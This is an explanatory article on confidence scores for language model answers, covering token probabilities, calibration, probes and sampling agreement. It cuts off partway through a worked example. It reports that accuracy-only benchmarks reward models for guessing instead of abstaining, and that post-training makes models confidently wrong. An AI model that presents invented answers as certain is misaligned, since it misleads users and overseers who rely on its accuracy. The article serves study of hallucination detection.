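# Confidence scores for language model answers, and how they differ from checking the finished text

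## What a confidence score for an answer is

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a system attaches to one answer from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A higher number means the answer is more likely to be correct. The system derives the number from the model's own behaviour, before anyone receives the answer and without access to the correct one. Researchers call this uncertainty quantification. The score lets the system hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person for review.

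Confidence scores are needed because a wrong answer can read like a correct one. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct expansion is Production Guild of Great Britain.

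A reader can't tell from the wording that these replies are wrong. GPT-5's reply began with a remark that the letters can stand for different things in different contexts, but that is true of most abbreviations, and the reply then presented its invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. Claude's reply has more detail than a correct answer would need, and a reader may well take the detail as evidence. Asking a model how confident it is doesn't necessarily help. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot that gave a wrong figure for Antarctica's record low temperature and then, when asked how confident it was, answered 100%.

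Answers like these are hallucinations, meaning plausible content that is false or unsupported. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, count any nonfactual content, while Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also count content that the supplied context does not support. If a summary adds a true sentence that is missing from the original document, it is a hallucination only under the second definition. The difference rarely matters for short factual questions, which most experiments on confidence scores use.

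When a model invents an expansion instead of answering "I don't know", Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher under this rule than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes the same pattern in a study by the Open Data Institute, a British research body, in which chatbots attempted every query, including those they answered incompletely or wrongly.

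Newer models do better. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives that figure for an unreleased Google model on one benchmark of factual questions. But the rate is an average for the model, so it is the same for every answer. Someone judging a single answer needs a number that can differ between answers.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model computed for its tokens.

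The software can either pick the most probable token every time or sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, their probabilities are roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. By convention, temperature 0 means that the software always picks the top token. Repeated answers are then the same or nearly the same, so anyone who wants to learn from the variation among answers has to sample at a temperature above zero.

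That variation can be informative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if it knew the date. Three attempts gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Each reply looks like an ordinary date on its own, and only the disagreement among the three suggests that something is wrong.

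Current models still vary in this way, even on material they mostly get right. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports accurate answers to many of the questions and a handful of clear inconsistencies. Some day-to-day changes may have causes other than sampling, such as a model update or a different web search.

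A confidence score can be based on disagreement among repeated answers to the same question, the token probabilities of a single answer, or a model's judgment of the answer.

### The score and the threshold

Bouchard and Chauhan, who work at the American health company CVS Health, give a formal definition that covers all of these. They treat the problem as classification: an answer either contains a hallucination or it does not. A scorer is a function

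ŝ : Y → [0, 1]

where Y is the set of possible answers, and higher values correspond to greater confidence. A threshold τ turns the score into a prediction:

ĥ(y) = 1 if ŝ(y) < τ, and ĥ(y) = 0 otherwise.

Here ĥ(y) = 1 means the scorer predicts a hallucination in answer y. With τ = 0.5, the scorer flags an answer that scores 0.42 and passes one that scores exactly 0.5. Raising τ to 0.9 usually catches more errors but also flags more good answers. Bouchard and Chauhan allow the scoring function to use inputs beyond the answer itself, such as further answers to the same question.

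The symbol h(y), without the hat, stands for the true grade, which is 1 if the answer contains a hallucination. Finding h(y) requires a person or a program with access to the facts. Researchers need h(y) to measure how good a scorer is, but it is not available to the scorer once the system is in use.

The definition fixes only a range and a direction, so a function that returned 0.7 for every answer would satisfy it. It does not require that answers with a score of 0.8 be right 80% of the time. A score with that property is a probability, but a scorer's output should be called one only after comparison with graded answers shows that it has the property.

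### What the score is about

A confidence score can apply to a token, a claim or a whole response. In a model's one-paragraph biography of a chemist, for example, each token has a probability, which may be low for the digits of a birth year and close to 1 for the grammatical words around them. A claim-level scorer gives a separate score to each of the paragraph's claims, perhaps a dozen, so a reader can see that the doubt concerns the birth year. A response-level scorer gives one score to the whole paragraph. Under Bouchard and Chauhan's definition, a single false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, which is workable for a one-line reply but rather coarse for a long one.

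A score can also describe the question instead of a particular answer. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, U(x), from confidence, C(x, s). Uncertainty depends only on the question x and measures how widely the model's possible answers spread. Confidence depends on both the question and one particular answer s. The paper illustrates the difference with the normal distribution, the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² describes the whole curve, so it corresponds to U. For a particular prediction y, −|y − μ|/σ corresponds to C, since it is highest when y is at the centre of the curve and falls as y moves away from it.

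U(x) and C(x, s) differ in practice when a model gives mixed answers. Suppose ten attempts at naming the capital of Australia produce "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. U(x) is one number for the whole question, so using it as a score gives Canberra and Sydney the same mark. C(x, s) scores each answer separately and can give Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, confidence in the particular answer predicted whether that answer was correct more reliably than U(x) did.

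Papers do not always use these terms this way. Shorinwa and colleagues treat uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable, and Kang and colleagues write U(x, y) for a score that belongs to a question and an answer together. An "uncertainty score" in a paper's title may therefore be either kind, and unlike a confidence score, it is usually higher for more doubtful answers.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

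A model's answers to the same question can vary because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more or better training data can reduce it. Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the correct digit is 5. The digit is fixed and anyone can compute it, so the error comes from the model.

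Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article contains a mathematical result about how common such gaps should be in pretrained models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong.

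A model's answers can also vary because the question has more than one good answer. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data can't remove it. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two years has no gap in its knowledge, but a score based on agreement would give each answer a lower score.

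A low score alone therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible, and the sensible response depends on the cause. Looking up a source may settle the square root of 2, but for the Super Bowl question the user has to say which year they mean. The two causes are difficult to separate, and Lin and colleagues, like most researchers in the area, measure their combined effect. They argue that the ranking still reflects missing knowledge as long as the questions are about equally open-ended. That is plausible for a set of trivia questions but seems much less safe for a public chatbot, which may receive a request for a poem right after a request for a drug dose.

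### When the system computes the score, and from what

A confidence score counts as generation-time if it exists before anyone receives the answer or acts on it, and if computing it requires no known correct answer. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a free software package for computing such scores, explains that the second condition matters because people who use a deployed model typically have no reference answer at that moment. Some scores can be computed while the text is still being generated, because each token's probability exists as soon as the token does. Despite the term, many scores need a finished draft. In their experiments, Bouchard and Chauhan took one answer to each question, drew fifteen more, and compared the fifteen with the original.

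The evidence a check uses does not depend on when the check runs. Before releasing a draft, a system can compare it with the document it is supposed to summarise or search the web for its claims. Bouchard and colleagues list both as alternatives to uncertainty quantification at generation time. Their package can also score answers that a model produced earlier, so a developer can study last month's answers with the same scorer that runs live. Only grading against reference answers is done mostly during testing, before a system goes into service.

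Here, "output-level checking" means testing the finished text against something outside the model's uncertainty, such as a reference answer, a source, a rule or a program run. People sometimes use the phrase more loosely for anything that grades an output, including confidence scores. In the PGGB case, an output-level check could involve looking up the fund Claude named in a list of securities on the New York Stock Exchange. A confidence score would depend on evidence such as whether Claude named the same fund when it answered again.

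### Calibration and ranking

Calibration, one of two common measures of a scorer, is how closely its scores match the frequency of correct answers. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), trace the idea to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 used the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and so on for every other value. In the same way, answers with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time.

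AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, with scores from three invented scorers.

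| Answer | Grade | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

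Scorer A gives every right answer a higher score than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But it is very poorly calibrated, because its average score is about 0.95 and only 60% of the answers are right. Scorer B gives every answer 0.6, which matches the share of right answers, so its calibration on these ten answers is perfect. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one.

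Scorer C is also calibrated. Of the five answers with a score of 0.8, four are right, and of the five with a score of 0.4, two are right. It also ranks answers better than chance. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10, and the lower score in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

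Lin and colleagues treat ranking and overconfidence as separate problems and put ranking first, and the table supports both choices. A developer with some graded answers could correct Scorer A by mapping scores of 0.94 and above to 1 and lower scores to 0, but no such mapping can correct Scorer B, because it gives every answer the same score. Without graded answers, the developer might naturally choose a threshold of 0.5 for Scorer A, which would accept all four wrong answers.

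## Scores read from a single generation

The simplest confidence scores come from an answer's token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan note that turning these probabilities into a score takes only simple arithmetic, which requires no extra generation and adds no delay. The model also computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, as it generates each token, and a small classifier can learn to compute a score from them. Both methods need only one answer.

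### Formulas for token probabilities

Let an answer y to a question x have L tokens, and let pₜ be the probability of token t given the question and the tokens before it. The sequence probability is the product of all of them:

P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

This is the chance that sampling at temperature 1 would produce exactly this text. Length-normalized token probability (LNTP) is the L-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

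LNTP(y) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Minimum token probability (MTP) keeps only the lowest value:

MTP(y) = min(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

Suppose the five tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.97. The sequence probability is about 0.36, the geometric mean is about 0.81 and the minimum is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would pass on the geometric mean but be flagged on the other two scores.

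Interfaces usually return the logarithm of each probability, the logprob. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for developers, explains that a logprob of 0 corresponds to a probability of 100% and that every other value is negative. Exponentiating the sum of the logprobs gives the sequence probability. In the example, the sum is about −1.03, and e^−1.03 is about 0.36. Dividing the sum by five before exponentiating gives the geometric mean. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, or about 1.23 here, and is higher when the model is less confident.

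Sequence probability tends to fall as an answer gets longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give a sequence probability of 0.82, and a hundred such tokens give 0.13. A full sentence therefore tends to score lower than a one-word answer with the same content.

The geometric mean is 0.98 in both cases, which solves that problem, but it can hide a single improbable token. If a 50-token answer has one token at 0.40 and the rest at 0.98, its geometric mean is 0.96. The token at 0.40 may be the year in a date, but averaging it with the grammatical words around it hides the doubt. The minimum would still be 0.40, but it is also affected by length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an improbable token, which may just be an unusual adjective.

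Which correction worked better varied with the type of question. Bouchard and Chauhan used both scores to classify answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro as right or wrong. The minimum did better on four sets of factual and multiple-choice questions, and the geometric mean did better on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

All three scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose. Token entropy also takes account of the alternatives:

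Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary at position t. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.40. If two other tokens have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.08 (using natural logarithms). If sixty other tokens have probabilities of 0.01 each, it is about 3.13. The minimum token probability would be 0.40 in both cases, even though the second spreads the remaining probability over many more tokens. Entropy rises with uncertainty and can exceed 1, so it must be converted before it can serve as a confidence score. Outside developers can usually only approximate it, because interfaces return only a few of the most likely tokens. OpenAI's guide gives a limit of five.

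### Wording and truth

Token probabilities apply to specific wording, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gives these three texts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 1, but no single version has a sequence probability above 0.5. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for an opinion question, where a small model's token probabilities spread over many phrasings of one stance.

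Wording can also make a doubtful answer look reliable. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so once a model has written something wrong, it may assign high probabilities to the tokens that follow. After "Guild of Great", for example, "Britain" is close to certain whether or not the organisation is a guild. The doubt may show only at the first token of a name, if at all.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the answer is one letter, but an answer with a high probability can still be wrong. An example in OpenAI's guide has GPT-4o reply "True" or "False" to indicate whether a short article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer a question. One question is which concepts Lovelace developed with Charles Babbage. The model replies "True" with a probability of 99.59%, although the article covers this only in part.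 The guide explains that this probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

Whether 99.59% deserves to be taken at face value depends on calibration, and that depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, using examples of good replies, people's preferences between replies, or rewards for answers that a program can verify. A base model is a model that has had no post-training.

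GPT-4 was an early case of calibration getting worse during post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on the model as finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. However, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on questions from the US medical licensing exam, options to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for options to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale.

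Later work suggests that calibration depends more on the training objective than on scale. Suppose, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. In pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, which is the calibrated value. Now suppose training instead gives one point for each right answer. Choosing A 60% of the time and B the rest earns 0.52 points on average, while choosing A every time earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

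In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the first half of this argument into a theory. If a base model were 70% confident on questions where it was 60% accurate, lowering its confidence would reduce its penalty, and pretraining should already have made this easy improvement. They tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models from four families. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

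Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained further on example replies, using the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, were both fairly well calibrated. A version with additional training on preferences between replies was much worse. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning, so their result concerns the spread of a model's answers, not the token probabilities of any one answer.

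Rewards for verified answers have a similar effect on token probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used such rewards to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, then tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. When scores are so close together, a small change in the threshold can move a large share of the answers across it. Overconfidence, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the score ranges where confidence was higher, also rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

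Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement for single answers in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put about 22,000 factual questions to five base models and the post-trained version of each, and scored each model's most probable answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table gives their counts of wrong answers with a score of at least 0.95, the share of right answers in that range (calculated from their counts), and the calibration error. For the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers.

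| Model | Wrong answers at 0.95 or more, base → post-trained | Share right at 0.95 or more | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

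Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, but correct answers with high scores also became roughly two to four times as common. For someone who releases only answers scoring above 0.95, the error rate among released answers (third column) matters more. It rose from 3 or 4% to between 11 and 26%. Accuracy over all questions also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, so worse answers account for some of the increase in calibration error.

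After post-training, Mistral-7B's high-scoring answers were still more likely to be right. It was right on 75% of the answers scoring above 0.95 and 31% of those scoring below. A developer can use the score to rank answers but can't read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the model itself and how much from the chat format, the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins. Huang and colleagues separately tested three models with plain prompts, and they attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Their counts from this test, which differ from those in the table, don't support this very well. For LLaMA-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the post-trained model with the chat format, but only to 108 without it. Removing the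 format also eliminated about two thirds of the increase for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a related finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

Some of the lost calibration can be recovered without graded answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a small base model as a reference to correct a post-trained model's confidence. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

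### Which models return logprobs

These scores require access to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, can compute all of them. Users of a company's interface see only what the company chooses to return.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested logprobs through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23% returned logprobs, with 5 to 20 alternatives for each token. These endpoints included all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral.

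For newer models from OpenAI and Google, the evidence about logprobs comes from developers' forums, not official documentation. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not support logprobs. Yet tests in the same thread obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The developer who opened the thread had turned reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternatives per token failed on some of these models, though at least one of the failures later disappeared.

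In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Someone replied that this is intended and that Google's 3.X models no longer return them. Neither post covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude models, so a developer should send a test request before designing a system that needs logprobs from any of them.

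Reasoning models would be a difficult case even with full access. The probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so 42 is a very probable answer after a mistaken calculation that ends in "so the total is 42". Nakkiran and colleagues also found that models were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, including base models that were well calibrated when they answered the same problems immediately.

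Logprobs can vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated around their averages. A provider processes many users' requests together and on different machines, which slightly changes the arithmetic. An answer that scores close to the threshold might therefore pass on one request and fail on the next, even if its text is identical.

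### Probes on internal activations

For each token, a language model passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the numbers by adding to them. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. Liang and colleagues argue that hidden states carry at least as much information as the token probabilities, because the model computes those probabilities from the last hidden state. In one of their illustrations, a small Qwen model gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

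A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract this information. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

r = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A linear probe computes r = σ(w·h + b), where σ is the logistic function, h is the model's hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. When w·h + b is 2, r is 0.88, and when it is −2, r is 0.12. Most hallucination probes estimate the risk of hallucination, so the confidence score is 1 − r. A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged and adds almost no computation, but using one requires access to the model's activations.

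A probe learns from labelled examples, and the labels determine what it detects. Kossen and colleagues based their labels on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question vary in meaning, rather than on whether each answer was right. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers to compute the semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state.

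This procedure doesn't require known correct answers, so any collection of questions will do. The ten extra answers are needed only during training. Afterwards, the probe can estimate entropy from one answer, or before the model has generated any, instead of from several. The probe can miss consistent errors, because a question on which the model always gives the same wrong answer is labeled as low-entropy.

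Kossen and colleagues probed hidden states at two points, the last token of the question and the end of the answer. At the end of the answer, the probe separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could use that earlier score to decide not to attempt a question. But the earlier score depends only on the question, so it can't distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one.

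Some of the highest figures are weaker evidence that the probe detects uncertainty than they appear. One set of biomedical questions included many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning, so a probe could score well just by recognising that type of question. A second experiment gives better evidence. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

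### Scoring each token as it appears

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token in answers of several paragraphs to catch invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They chose these details because each occupies a definite run of tokens, whereas a claim may be clear only at the end of a sentence.

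Obeso and colleagues had several open-weight models write long, detailed answers on topics such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, then picked out the names, dates and other details, searched the web for evidence, and labeled each detail as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. Any detail not labeled as supported counted as a hallucination.

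A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In another check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe trained on such labels may learn some of their mistakes, and mistakes in the test labels make its measured performance less accurate.

Token labels can also be too broad. If a model writes "born in 2002" and gets the year wrong, perhaps only the final "02" is incorrect, but the label covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained the probe first to match the label on every token, then mainly to give a high score to at least one token in each false phrase and low scores to all the tokens in each true one.

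As the model generates an answer, the probe reads the hidden state for each new token and produces a risk score in the same pass through the model. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens. An interface could highlight risky words as they appear, or the system could stop the answer midway.

Mathematics solutions have no such details to check, so Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score in each solution. The same rule would give any answer a response-level score, but, as with minimum token probability, one false alarm is enough to mark a long answer as unreliable.

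The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a probe trained together with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model.

| Test material | Perplexity | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
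| Mathematics solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe's advantage over token probabilities is largest for long answers, where an improbable token often reflects a choice of wording. The advantage can disappear for short answers. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues penalized departures from the original model's token probabilities during training. A moderate penalty kept AUROC at 0.89 for the 8B model on long factual answers and left its output nearly unchanged.

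The best probe catches about 70% of the false details in long factual answers if it is allowed to flag 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for deployment. The probe is also not designed to catch errors that wrongly combine real things, such as crediting a real book to a real author who didn't write it.

### How probes transfer to new material

A probe can learn the peculiarities of its training questions instead of general signs of error. For instance, it might learn that the model is bad at chemistry, which wouldn't help it predict errors on law questions. Kossen and colleagues checked for this by training probes on all but one of their question sets and testing them on the one left out. On familiar material, probes trained on semantic entropy and probes trained on correctness predicted wrong answers about equally well. On unfamiliar material, the semantic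 entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to find in its hidden states than the truth is, because uncertainty is a property of the model and truth is a property of the world. Semantic entropy computed from ten generated answers still did better than either kind of probe.

Obeso and colleagues trained their probe on neither the medical answers nor the mathematics solutions in the table above, so both also test transfer. The medical result matches the one on familiar material. The mathematics result is more surprising for a probe trained on names and dates, and suggests that it detects some more general sign of error.

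The length of the training answers mattered more than their subject. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of specialised probes when tested on short ones, but those trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind specialised probes on long ones, no matter how many training examples they had. Short trivia questions are much cheaper to label, but training on them is a poor substitute for training on the long answers people often request from chatbots.

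Probes also worked on text from other models. When one model read another's answer and a probe scored the reader's activations, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the reader's own answers. This makes it possible to score a closed model's answers, because an open-weight model can read the text it returns. However, a second model must process every answer, and detection was harder when a larger model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small reader may lack the knowledge to judge it.

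More recent papers use small neural networks as probes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with one, on the grounds that a weighted sum misses more complex patterns, and reports better token-level detection. *HALP* (2026) applies such probes to models that answer questions about images, and estimates the risk of a hallucination before the model writes its first token.

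*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports less favourable results for probes, which it tested on seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. In all six models above 410 million, scores based on output confidence had a higher AUROC than the probes, by 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B. In models below 400 million, the probes were close to guessing. In the larger models, the probes gave an early signal that tended to be strongest before the first token, although the evidence for that timing was statistically significant in only two models. Pushing the activations along the direction that the probe had found did not correct any answers.

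These results appear to conflict with those of Obeso and colleagues, but the two studies used different models. Obeso and colleagues also had roughly 25,000 labelled answers and concentrated on long text, where token probabilities are weakest. Hidden states may contain more information than token probabilities, but a probe has to learn from examples how to extract it, while a geometric mean of token probabilities needs no training. For short answers from a model that returns logprobs, a developer should compare any probe with the geometric mean before paying for many labels.

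## Scores from agreement among repeated answers

A system can put the same question to a model several times and score an answer by how well the other answers agree with it. This requires only the text of the answers, so it works even with models that return no logprobs. Researchers call such scorers black-box, and call those that need token probabilities or activations white-box. The main drawback is that each score takes several generations instead of one.

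### Why disagreement suggests missing knowledge

If a model has learned a fact well, most of its probability goes to different wordings of that fact, and sampling usually returns the same answer. If it hasn't, the probability spreads over several plausible answers, and the answer varies from sample to sample. Suppose a model gives the correct year of a battle a total probability of 0.95. Five sampled answers will all give that year about 77% of the time. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten years, five samples will all agree about once in 10,000 attempts.

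Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call answers "confabulations" when they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the draws in sampling. In one of their examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the G12C variant of the KRAS protein, and sometimes names G12D, and either answer looks authoritative by itself.

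Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than disagreement is of a wrong one. A model that learned a popular misconception will repeat it consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors. Answers can also disagree for a harmless reason, such as an ambiguous question.

### From a draft to a score

The system first generates an answer, called the original, which is normally the only one the user sees. Many experiments use a low temperature for this step, so that the original is close to the model's most probable answer. The system then sends the same prompt m more times at a temperature above zero, compares the resulting samples with the original, and turns the comparisons into a score. Bouchard and Chauhan's software package has an option to release the answer with the least uncertainty instead of the original.

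Suppose the question is when the composer Gustav Holst was born. The original answer is "1874", which is correct, and four samples are "1874", "1874", "September 1874" and "1872".

Exact match rate (EMR) is the share of samples that are identical to the original:

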